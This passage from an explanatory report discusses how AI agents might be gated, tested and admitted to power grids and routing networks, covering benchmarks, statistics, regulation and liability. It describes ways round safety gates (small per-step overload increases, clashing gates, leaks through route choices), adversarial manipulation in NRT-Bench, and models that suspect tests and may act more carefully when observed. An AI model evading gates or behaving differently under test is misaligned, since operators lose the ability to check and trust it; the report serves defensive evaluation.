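The strictest gate failed every time because no first step could solve the whole problem. TwinGridShield has this kind of rule, so it would refuse each step and refer the emergency to an operator.

Judging by the total is misleading because an improvement in one place can hide damage in another. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is now almost twice as overloaded. The gate that checked each line separately refused such actions, and the agent went on to propose something better. (Zhou and colleagues used only emergencies that a conventional optimiser could solve. Over their full set of 24, the gate that judged by the total did better, recovering in 96 of 120 attempts against 120 of 120.)

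### Steps that are harmless one at a time

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a series of individually permitted actions can break a rule about the system as a whole. But if a gate has an accurate model and checks the complete state that each action would lead to, every action it approves leaves the system within the limits, however long the series. The risk remains for rules that this kind of check doesn't cover.

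Some rules limit each change instead of the result. The most successful gate in Zhou and colleagues' test lets an overload grow by 5% per step, to allow for imprecise controls. An attacker could therefore increase the overload by about 48% over eight steps (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48) without the gate refusing any of them. A limit measured from the starting point would prevent this.

Several gates can also approve actions that clash. Suppose a power line has 100 megawatts to spare, and two agents with separate gates each propose to send 60 more over it. Both gates approve, and the line is overloaded by 20 megawatts. The review by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describes a similar problem in networks, where a change that is safe in one part becomes unsafe because of maintenance or a shared resource in another.

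The hardest rules to enforce concern why an agent did something. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, the offers reveal the secret, although each offer is acceptable by itself. They prove that a gate can't detect any violation of this type if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. An agent running a network might reveal a customer's plans in the same way through the routes it chooses. To find out, someone would have to run the agent twice with only the secret changed, which is easy enough in a lab but hard on a live network.

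A more practical way to prevent clashes between gates is to have all the agents send their proposals to one gate, which can handle them in order and subtract the capacity it has already committed. All the agents then depend on that gate. If it stops, the speakers keep their last settings, and the agents can't respond when the next line fails.

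## How could an agent be tested before it is admitted?

A gate can block only what its rules cover, so an operator who admits an agent also needs evidence that the agent usually decides well. New members of power grids already have to provide such evidence. Battery owners must show that their equipment responds correctly before they can sell certain services, and people who run control rooms in North America must pass an exam.

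### An hour and a half of tests for a battery

Great Britain's grid operator, NESO, pays the owners of batteries and other plants to correct sudden changes in frequency. In a service called Dynamic Containment, a plant has to deliver its full contracted power within one second if the frequency is half a hertz off target. Before an owner can bid to supply this service, the plant has to pass a prequalification test. NESO's *Testing Guidance (DC, DM, DR)* sets out four parts:

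1. Testers feed the plant's controls a false frequency signal. It jumps from 50 hertz to 12 other values, one at a time, and stays at each for three minutes.
2. The signal sweeps across the whole range, once in each direction.
3. The signal holds the plant at full response for 15 minutes, first for high frequency and then for low.
4. The plant responds to the grid's real frequency for 15 minutes.

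To pass, the plant has to deliver 37% of its contracted power when the signal drops to 49.7 hertz, with a tolerance of 3% of the contracted amount. A 50-megawatt battery has to supply 18.5 megawatts, give or take 1.5, and its response has to start within 0.55 seconds. At 49.99 hertz it should do nothing. NESO doesn't accept simulated tests. The readings have to be taken at the actual site, 20 times a second, and an independent expert has to verify them.

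The whole programme takes about 90 minutes. A test this short is convincing because the plant has one input and one output, and NESO knows the right output for every input. An agent that sets link costs may take in hundreds of readings as well as tickets and messages, and often nobody knows in advance which costs it should set.

The test also wouldn't reveal much about an agent that decides when to offer a battery's power, because a conventional controller follows the frequency and would pass no matter which agent made the offers.

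Some of the rules around the test would suit agents. NESO requires a new test before an owner can register more capacity. European rules that Britain has kept require grid operators to reassess plants that provide this kind of reserve at least every five years and whenever the equipment changes. For an agent, a new model version would be a change of equipment. In Finland, Fingrid's *Requirements for the Reliability of Reserve Provision* (2026) cover cybersecurity, backups for central functions and the handling of exceptions, separately from the prequalification tests. That makes sense because a perfect response to frequency doesn't show what happens when the owner's server fails.

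### An exam for people

The exam for North American control-room staff tests their knowledge of job skills and reliability standards, according to NERC. Operators keep their certificate by completing approved courses.

An exam for human operators can be fairly short because employers can take a lot about people for granted. Someone who can explain how to relieve an overloaded line will probably also notice that a screen has frozen, and will ask questions if an instruction makes no sense. Language models have a less familiar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and the exam questions may have been in their training data.

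Practical tasks are therefore more informative than questions. *NetAgentBench* (2026) takes its difficulty levels from Cisco's certifications for network engineers, but makes agents do the work. Its five tasks range from basic routing between four routers to finding a fault in a company's BGP filters.

### From an emulated network to live traffic

Engineers usually test software in stages, with more at stake each time. A routing agent would start in an emulated network, which runs real router software on ordinary computers. A power grid agent would start in a digital twin, a simulation regularly updated with measurements from the real grid.

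*The Demo Broke and the Agent Fixed It* (Mattke, 2026) describes a demonstration of this stage by Taran Deshpande, an engineer at Cisco. From a single prompt, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 designed and started a network of four routers. BGP came up but no routes arrived. The agent concluded that its own configuration was wrong, rewrote it, restarted all four routers and got the network working. Deshpande said that about 50 test runs had all ended in a working network, although some took more attempts than others.

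On a live network, the failed attempts would have caused outages. An admission test therefore has to count every harmful step, even if the agent later repairs the damage.

Emulation also allows fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause faults such as a cut link, delayed messages or a false sensor reading. Tests of grid agents often leave out false readings. Xia points out that PowerAgentBench, a set of tests for grid agents, varies the state of the grid but never corrupts the agent's evidence. An agent could do well on it and still be misled by an alarm system that fails silently, as FirstEnergy's operators were in 2003.

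In July 2026 the US government announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other industrial control systems. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that traditional benchmarks change only the model, although performance also depends on instructions, tools and the environment. Stormbreaker's users can change one of these at a time and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails, which reveals more than a pass at one fixed level of difficulty. The announcement includes no results.

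The next stage is shadow operation, in which the operator runs the agent on live inputs and records its outputs without using them. The agent encounters real faults and messy data, and its mistakes harm nobody. But the operator can't observe the effects of decisions that are never carried out. If the agent proposes raising the cost of B's link in the four-router network from 1 to 10, the cost stays at 1, so the operator can't learn whether the detour through C would have been overloaded. Likewise, two batteries whose agents each try to supply a grid's whole shortfall would both look perfect, because the overshoot occurs only when both act.

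An operator has to give the agent a small share of the live system to observe the consequences of its actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends a canary rollout, in which a change reaches a small part of the system first and conventional software reverses it if a measurement crosses a set limit. An agent might start with one address block that carries unimportant traffic, or with a single battery. Starting with test addresses from PEERING or as a non-voting member of a Raft group would carry even less risk.

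The software that removes the agent should measure what customers experience, such as lost packets, rather than rely on the agent's own reports. It should also leave a conventional speaker running, so that removing the agent doesn't also withdraw its good routes.

A small trial can't reveal problems that appear only at large scale. Germany's 50.2-hertz rule was harmless while few people had solar panels. In Australia, Eschenbaum found no sign that shared bidding software raised prices when one supplier ran less than about 30% of the relevant battery capacity. An operator who expands an agent's share in steps would have to look for new effects at every step.

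There is little published experience with these later stages. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which covers work up to August 2026, found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change configurations or run continuously.

### What the benchmarks have found

Most published results come from the first stage. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents emulated networks with several routers and up to 20 turns to configure them. Hidden tests then checked whether the network behaved as the task required.

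Two related benchmarks cover power grids. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on identifying which pairs of line failures would most overload a standard test grid. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) had two tasks about how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In one, the agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant. In the other, it had to rank ten short circuits by severity, simulate the worst three and evaluate remedies.

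| Benchmark | Measure | Best models | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetConfArena | Tasks passed, out of 480 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 85.2% | Qwen3 8B: 4.6% |
| PowerAgentBench-SS | Share of the 20 worst cases found and reported | GPT-5.5: 30% | Mistral-Nemo 12B: 1% |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn, repair | Successful runs | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6: 10 of 10 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 9 of 10 |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn, ranking | Runs completed within the rules | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 10 of 10 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: 0 of 10 |

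DeepSeek's network configurations passed 96% of the individual checks, but they passed every check in only 85.2% of the tasks. Its pass rate fell to 73.8% when the researchers turned on its "thinking" mode, which makes a model reason at length before it acts. In 7.9% of those runs, the agent submitted the task without configuring anything. In some of these failures, it tried to take several actions in one turn, received an error message, and gave up.

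The hidden tests in NetConfArena mostly check what each task asked for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass them all and still leak routes or break a connection elsewhere. This is a serious gap when testing a future member of a control plane, because the main concern is harm to other members.

The test grid in PowerAgentBench-SS has 46 lines that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs, and each agent could simulate only 80 of them. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average, compared with 8% for random choice, but a simple program that picked pairs of heavily loaded lines found 52%. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely between eight versions of the same grid, and none of the language models used the tool for reducing overloads. Any admission test should include the simplest conventional program that does the same job, since an agent that can't outperform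 it adds little.

Mylonas and colleagues credited an agent only for cases it had both simulated and reported. Reporting would matter in a control room too, because operators can't act on a warning they never receive. Command-R, a model with public weights, found about 13% of the worst cases but usually didn't submit a report, so it scored 2%.

A perfect score in the ranking task means that the model completed the steps within its limits, but not that its ranking was right. The repair task is more informative. The agent could change four settings, had five attempts, and got no credit for a repair that changed anything else, even if the simulation then ran perfectly. Operators could apply the same rule when testing an agent for admission.

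Other results suggest that agents do worse when a problem involves more of a system. In *PowerBench* (2026), models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several together, and many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repaired 17 of 39 grid cases with limit violations. They propose scoring agents on usefulness, whether their numbers come from a trusted solver, whether they fail safely, and cost and speed. Failing safely probably matters most for a standing member, but few benchmarks measure it.

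Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests. But the tests mostly resemble an engineer's desk work. They don't require an agent to stay in a protocol for weeks, respond on time and cope with neighbours that react to it.

### A simulated control room under attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against deliberate manipulation. Five agents with different roles, all using the same model, ran a simplified text simulation of a nuclear power plant while another program sent them misleading messages for up to ten turns. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the agents wrote.

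The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against teams using four fairly small models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. In a separate experiment, the attacking program wrote new messages during each session in response to what the team did. It succeeded in 24% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 38% against Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku had the best result of the four models in the replay. The two experiments used different sets of sessions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of attacks. An agent that passes a fixed list of attacks may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

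With ten extra safeguards switched on, the success rate of attacks fell from 27% to 20% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose slightly for Haiku, from 36% to 39%. Lee, Choi and colleagues suspect that the safeguards recognised only actions in a structured format, which Haiku used less consistently. The better gates for grid agents avoid this problem by making every command pass through them. Even so, an operator who changes the model should retest the agent and its safeguards together.

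Of the 149 replayed attacks, 50 succeeded against at least one model and none succeeded against all four. This is close to what chance would produce. If the four models failed independently at the observed rates, about 55 attacks would succeed against at least one model and almost certainly none against all four. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models have largely separate weaknesses, which would help anyone who wants several models to check each other. Each model faced each attack only once, and the same model might fail against different attacks if tested again.

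### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

At 95% confidence, the error rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, though it may be much lower. An agent that made a decision every four seconds, roughly the pace of automatic generation control, would make 21,600 decisions a day, so an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 65 errors a day.

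The consequences of an error every 22 minutes depend on the agent's job. If it sends a slightly wrong signal to one power plant, the other plants will probably correct for it without anyone noticing. But if it keeps announcing wrong routes, neighbouring networks will soon disconnect it.

If an agent completes a large number of trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Ten successes in ten runs, the best result in PowerAgentBench-Dyn, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Deshpande's 50 working networks are compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. A single error in 1,000 trials raises the limit from 0.3% to almost 0.5%.

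The same rule works for time. To show that an agent makes fewer than one error a day, an operator needs about three days without errors. Showing that it causes a major failure less than once in ten years would take about 30 years without one. Operators can't establish that kind of reliability by watching the agent, so they have to limit how much harm one error can do or run simulations that concentrate on dangerous situations.

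### Rare events, repeated trials and new versions

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the agent's future work. Suppose a dangerous combination of faults comes up once in 10,000 decisions. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 ordinary trials never include it, so an agent that fails every time it occurs could still have a perfect record. In operation, at 21,600 decisions a day, that agent would fail about twice a day.

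Testers should deliberately include such situations, but they can include only the ones they think of. Facebook's regular drills, for example, had never included the loss of its backbone.

Trials also contain less information when they resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios, each run 50 times with small changes, and the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.5. The formula that Kohli uses for models' votes works here too:

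50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Fifty runs of one scenario provide about as much evidence as two independent trials, so the whole test provides about as much as 39. This raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.3% to roughly 7%. NetConfArena has a mild version of this problem, because its 480 tasks are five variations on each of 96 templates. Liu and colleagues note that the variations don't create fundamentally different situations. Live operation can be even more repetitive. If B's link hardly changes for an hour, an agent that reconsiders it every four seconds makes the same decision 900 times.

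A test result also applies only to the version tested. In NetConfArena, changing one setting shifted DeepSeek's pass rate by more than 11 percentage points, and a new model version or a rewritten prompt could change an agent's behaviour at least as much. If the provider replaces the model every 60 days, even an error-free record over that period only rules out an error rate above one every 20 days, and the count restarts with each new model.

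An operator can keep a version for longer by running a model with public weights on its own computers, but it would then miss improvements in newer models, including fixes for known weaknesses. Rerunning a large set of automated tests for each version takes little effort, but repeating months of live operation takes a lot.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a battery, a language model may be able to detect whether the frequency signal it receives is real. Models sometimes write during a test that they seem to be in one.

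Such suspicion weakens the statistical argument, which depends on the agent treating test cases like real ones, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves any better during tests. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, even a million clean trials could understate its error rate in live operation.

Emulated networks contain plenty of clues that a model is being tested. They often use network numbers reserved for private use, carry no customer traffic, and fail in unusual ways. Testers can hide some of this by replaying real traffic and adding long uneventful periods. Shadow operation hides the test better because the inputs are real, though an agent might notice that its decisions never take effect. Operators could also compare the agent's decisions before and after it goes live. If it starts making riskier choices in similar situations, they should remove it.

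### Tests that reached real systems

More realistic tests carry their own risk. For example, testers might connect an emulated network to the internet so that the agent can look things up, as it would once deployed. If the agent also has a login to a real router, it could change that router's settings by mistake.

Testers shouldn't count on the agent to recognize a harmful change and hold back. Even an agent that can explain in a written exam why a change would be harmful might still make it.

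When an agent is tested in emulation, the obvious precaution is to isolate the test environment. NRT-Bench, for example, runs in a container without internet access. A live trial cannot be isolated this way because the agent has to affect a real system.

A live trial can disrupt networks well beyond the experiment, as happened on 27 August 2010. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, and researchers at Duke University were experimenting with new kinds of information in BGP. They announced a route to one of RIPE NCC's address blocks with an unusual but valid attribute. Some Cisco routers had a bug that damaged the attribute as they passed it on. Neighbouring routers received a malformed message and closed the sessions, which disrupted routes to roughly 1% of the internet's address blocks. RIPE NCC stopped the announcement after about half an hour.

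The 2010 experiment used the registry's own addresses and followed the protocol's rules, but it still disrupted networks whose owners had not agreed to take part. The PEERING researchers ran into a similar bug in other software in 2019. An emulated network could have revealed the 2010 bug only if it had included the affected Cisco software. Nobody can copy every router on the internet, so an agent's first live announcements will always reach some equipment that was missing from the tests. The operator should limit those announcements to kinds of message that are already common, and keep someone on duty who can withdraw them.

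## Who decides on admission, and who answers for a failure?

Somebody still has to admit an agent to the control plane, however well it does in tests. On the internet, a neighbouring network opens a session to it. On a power grid, the system operator registers the plant it runs, and in a consensus group, an administrator usually adds it to a membership list. None of them routinely has to find out whether a language model makes the decisions.

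### Who lets a member in

A company that wants to join the internet's routing gets a network number from a regional registry, which checks that the company exists but not that it can run a router. The company then needs at least one neighbouring network willing to open a BGP session with it. Each pair of networks decides for itself whether to connect. In a 2016 survey by Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet exchange points, more than 99.9% of about 1.9 million peering arrangements had no written contract. Some exchange points keep a new member's port in quarantine until they have checked it for stray traffic, but they don't examine how the member chooses its routes.

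A network can refuse an AI agent for any reason, but refusal alone achieves little, because the agent's routes can still reach that network through another provider that accepts the agent.

Grid operators have more control over entry but less freedom to use it. In most of the United States, owners connect their plants under a tariff, a public set of terms approved by FERC, the federal energy regulator. The tariff treats similar applicants alike. An operator that wanted to turn away AI-run batteries, or require extra tests for them, would probably need FERC to approve new terms first. Existing plant tests and control-room staff exams mostly don't cover the software that decides what a battery offers.

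In a private consensus group, the administrator adds a member with a command, and the existing members record the change without checking whether the new member is suitable. The administrator normally works for the company that owns all the machines, so an agent is unlikely to join unnoticed. A public blockchain has no such administrator. On Ethereum, anyone who deposits at least 32 ether can run a validator after waiting in a queue, and the protocol doesn't check what software it runs.

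### Do neighbours have to know?

When two BGP speakers open a session, they exchange a protocol version, network numbers, a hold time, identifiers and a list of optional features. None of these shows whether a model picks the routes. A provider can require disclosure in its contract, but no general rule does. NCFED requires both operators' consent, though only for its own channel between agents.

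The EU's AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but only if they interact with it directly. This duty would cover an agent that emails a neighbouring network's engineer, but not one that sends a route to that network's router.

Disclosure would help most on power grids, where an operator must know which batteries share an AI model before it can cap their total capacity. It would help less in routing, where a neighbouring network would depend on the same filters even if it knew about the model.

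### The EU AI Act's safety components

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider has to manage the system's risks and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has to report this within two days of learning about it. The company that uses the system has to assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

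A network operator that builds its own agent on another company's model would usually count as the agent's provider and so take on both sets of duties.

It's hard to tell which agents are safety components. The 2024 definition covers components that fulfil a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the binding articles, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Grids can't function without dispatch, nor networks without routing, so agents that do this work may not fit the recital's description.

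| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects equipment to prevent physical damage | Probably | It directly protects the infrastructure |
| Sends dispatch instructions | Unclear | The grid needs dispatch to function, but a failure could endanger people |
| Sets link costs in a public network | Unclear | Same conflict between the definition and the recital |
| Offers a battery's power on the market | Probably not | Its purpose is trading |
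| Only detects cyberattacks | No, according to the recital | The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Prepares material for an engineer's decision | Often not | The Act exempts some preparatory tasks |

Under the recital's interpretation, a model used as a gate would be more clearly high-risk than the agent whose actions it checked. This would be odd, because the agent is more likely to cause the harm.

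The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An operator who admits an agent in November 2027 could claim this exemption, at least until someone replaces the model.

### North American standards

NERC drafts reliability standards for North America, and FERC's approval makes them binding in the United States. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved new security rules, mainly for "low-impact" systems, whose loss would do the grid relatively little harm.

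NERC drafted most of its security standards, known as CIP, before generative AI became common, and they neither allow nor forbid it. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who writes about grid security, explains that the standards cover systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes. He writes that a model is outside the standards if it advises an authorised dispatcher, who then acts on the advice, but that a model that opened a circuit breaker itself would need the kind of access reserved for people who have passed a background check and been trained.

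Alrich, who followed a discussion among well-known people in the field about how to extend the standards to AI, strongly opposes treating agents like trained staff. One reason is that nobody can know in advance that an agent will never invent an emergency, and Alrich thinks the grid needs 100% certainty. No relay or person meets that standard, as the 2003 blackout showed, so it can't be the test for admission. Alrich's better reason is that a supplier who stops a model from making one mistake can't be sure that it won't make a similar one, whereas tests can show that an engineer's correction to a relay's setting has removed the fault.

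NERC's plans hardly deal with AI as an operator. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) evaluates the security standards against new risks, and its scope included AI. But *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists no recommendation specific to AI. In a survey with 88 responses, the industry ranked the targeting of AI tools 18th among 21 risks, and that item concerns attackers, not an agent that makes a bad decision by itself.

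Elsewhere, NERC has mostly treated AI as a helpful tool or as a consumer of power. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a government request that followed a 2023 executive order, concentrates on the potential benefits for reliability. Patel reports that the standards NERC sent to FERC in November apply to the data centres that AI runs in. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning in real-time operation as decision support that gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster.

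The roadmap's most relevant finding for AI agents is that most of the equipment running the grid is now outside the stricter rules for medium- and high-impact systems. Aggregators, companies that control many small batteries and other devices together, aren't subject to even the minimum requirements of the CIP standards. Yet they are among the most likely places for an early AI member, because people can't dispatch thousands of small devices by hand.

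Rules on cloud computing may matter sooner than any rule on AI, since most large models run in a supplier's data centre. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series", a parallel and more flexible set of security standards for cloud and third-party systems. NERC has made its cloud project a high priority but was still collecting informal comments in August 2026.

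### The December 2025 guidance

The closest thing to official advice on admitting an agent is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a power plant.

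The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safety. CISA and its partners warn that a model of a physical process can become less accurate over time, and that using AI can lead to safety procedures being bypassed. They also strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

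The advice is voluntary and addressed to the equipment's owner. An owner could cite it as a reason to keep an agent out, but a neighbouring network or plant can't enforce it. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills applies it to plants that use AI to find equipment faults, plan maintenance and help staff decide faster. People can still disregard the model's output in all of these uses.

### The Carnegie paper

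The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a broader warning on 3 December 2026. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and the three expect the stakes to be higher this time. A faulty model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, but one that controls a utility could leave people without power or water.

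Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI increasingly helps manage power grids and communications networks, and it needs electricity, water and communications to run. They add that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in during a failure or reverse the decision to use it.

They propose that federal and state governments, companies and other organisations apply established ways of managing risky technology now, while investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that one failure doesn't spread to the rest.

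The paper covers AI in infrastructure generally, so its evidence doesn't show how risky standing membership is. But the argument for acting early is especially strong for agents that are standing members, because other participants come to rely on their messages. An operator can stop using an advisory tool in an afternoon, but replacing an agent that dispatches a tenth of a region's batteries would take much longer, particularly if the staff who used to do that work have left.

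### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November and to disclose their AI policies. So far this is closer to an inventory, though Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission plans to compare the policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

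The commission is concerned that AI systems are prone to hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittleness, which could affect the safety of critical infrastructure. The uses reported so far are fairly modest. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early.

The order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes both a demand-forecasting tool and an agent that sends dispatch instructions. The inventory will help with admission decisions only if it separates the two, for instance by stating whether a person approves each action. The order is addressed to utilities, so an independent owner whose agent offers a battery's power on the wholesale market would probably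 not have to file.

### The case against new admission rules

One objection is that a rule could keep a good tool out for years, which would also do harm, even though nobody would see the outages the tool might have prevented. Grid operators have to respond quickly to changes in demand and generation, and ERCOT argues that machine learning can help them do so. A detailed rule about language models might also be out of date before FERC approved it. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, said the grid is changing faster than NERC can develop standards.

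The other objection is duplication. NERC writes in its roadmap that better security "does not mean layering new compliance requirements indiscriminately". In the EU, large network operators already have to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours under a cybersecurity law called NIS2. (The AI Act narrows its own reporting duty for companies that already have equivalent ones.)

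In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, Keirsten Brager argues that utilities can base their governance of agents on the process they already use to approve changes. One of NERC's standards requires utilities to record a baseline of each system's configuration and control changes to it. But Brager points out that when a supplier updates a model in its own data centre, the advice an operator sees can change while everything in the baseline stays the same. Brager therefore wants utilities to decide which changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions should trigger a review.

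These objections are stronger against rules for every AI tool than against rules for standing members. NERC wants stronger standards where threats have outgrown the existing ones, and ERCOT's example is a tool that advises people. The best argument against a special rule for AI is that it would miss conventional programs that can do the same harm. It would not have covered the optimiser behind the 2019 route leak or Germany's solar inverters. A rule based on how much of the system one member can harm would cover them too.

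### Who answers for a failure

Regulators usually hold the operator responsible, whoever or whatever made the mistake. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout that began when one of its engineers switched off protective equipment while looking for a fault. Optus paid more than 12 million Australian dollars over its handling of emergency calls in the 2023 outage, although the limits that disconnected its routers were the manufacturer's defaults. A company would be unlikely to avoid such a penalty by blaming its AI agent.

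It's less clear who would compensate the people and companies harmed by a failure. When one network's false route causes another to lose traffic, the two usually have no contract, and courts in common-law countries rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. No court appears to have held a network liable to others for an accidental route leak, whether or not AI was involved.

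An operator might try to recover its losses from the model's supplier, but software contracts normally cap damages. A current dispute over conventional software could show how far courts will enforce those caps. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike after a faulty update disabled the airline's computers in July 2024, and put its losses at about $500 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, to which the cap may not apply.

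In the EU, a new directive on product liability covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can be liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury or damage to private property. If an agent's error cut off a hospital's power, an injured patient might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover lost income. The European Commission also proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in cases about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

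Proof would be difficult in any of these cases. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Sometimes it isn't even clear whether an agent was involved. Ampyx Cyber cites RubyGems, a software package distribution service that removed more than 500 malicious packages after a campaign in May 2026. Outside researchers attributed the campaign to AI agents, but RubyGems couldn't tell from its own evidence whether they were right.

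Responsibility is hardest to assign when every member behaved reasonably. If three networks' agents choose policies that together can never settle, each owner can point out that its policy was harmless until the others chose theirs. Competition law has a similar gap. It mainly forbids agreements between rivals, so bidding programs that separately learn to keep prices high may not break it, even though consumers pay the same as they would under an illegal cartel.
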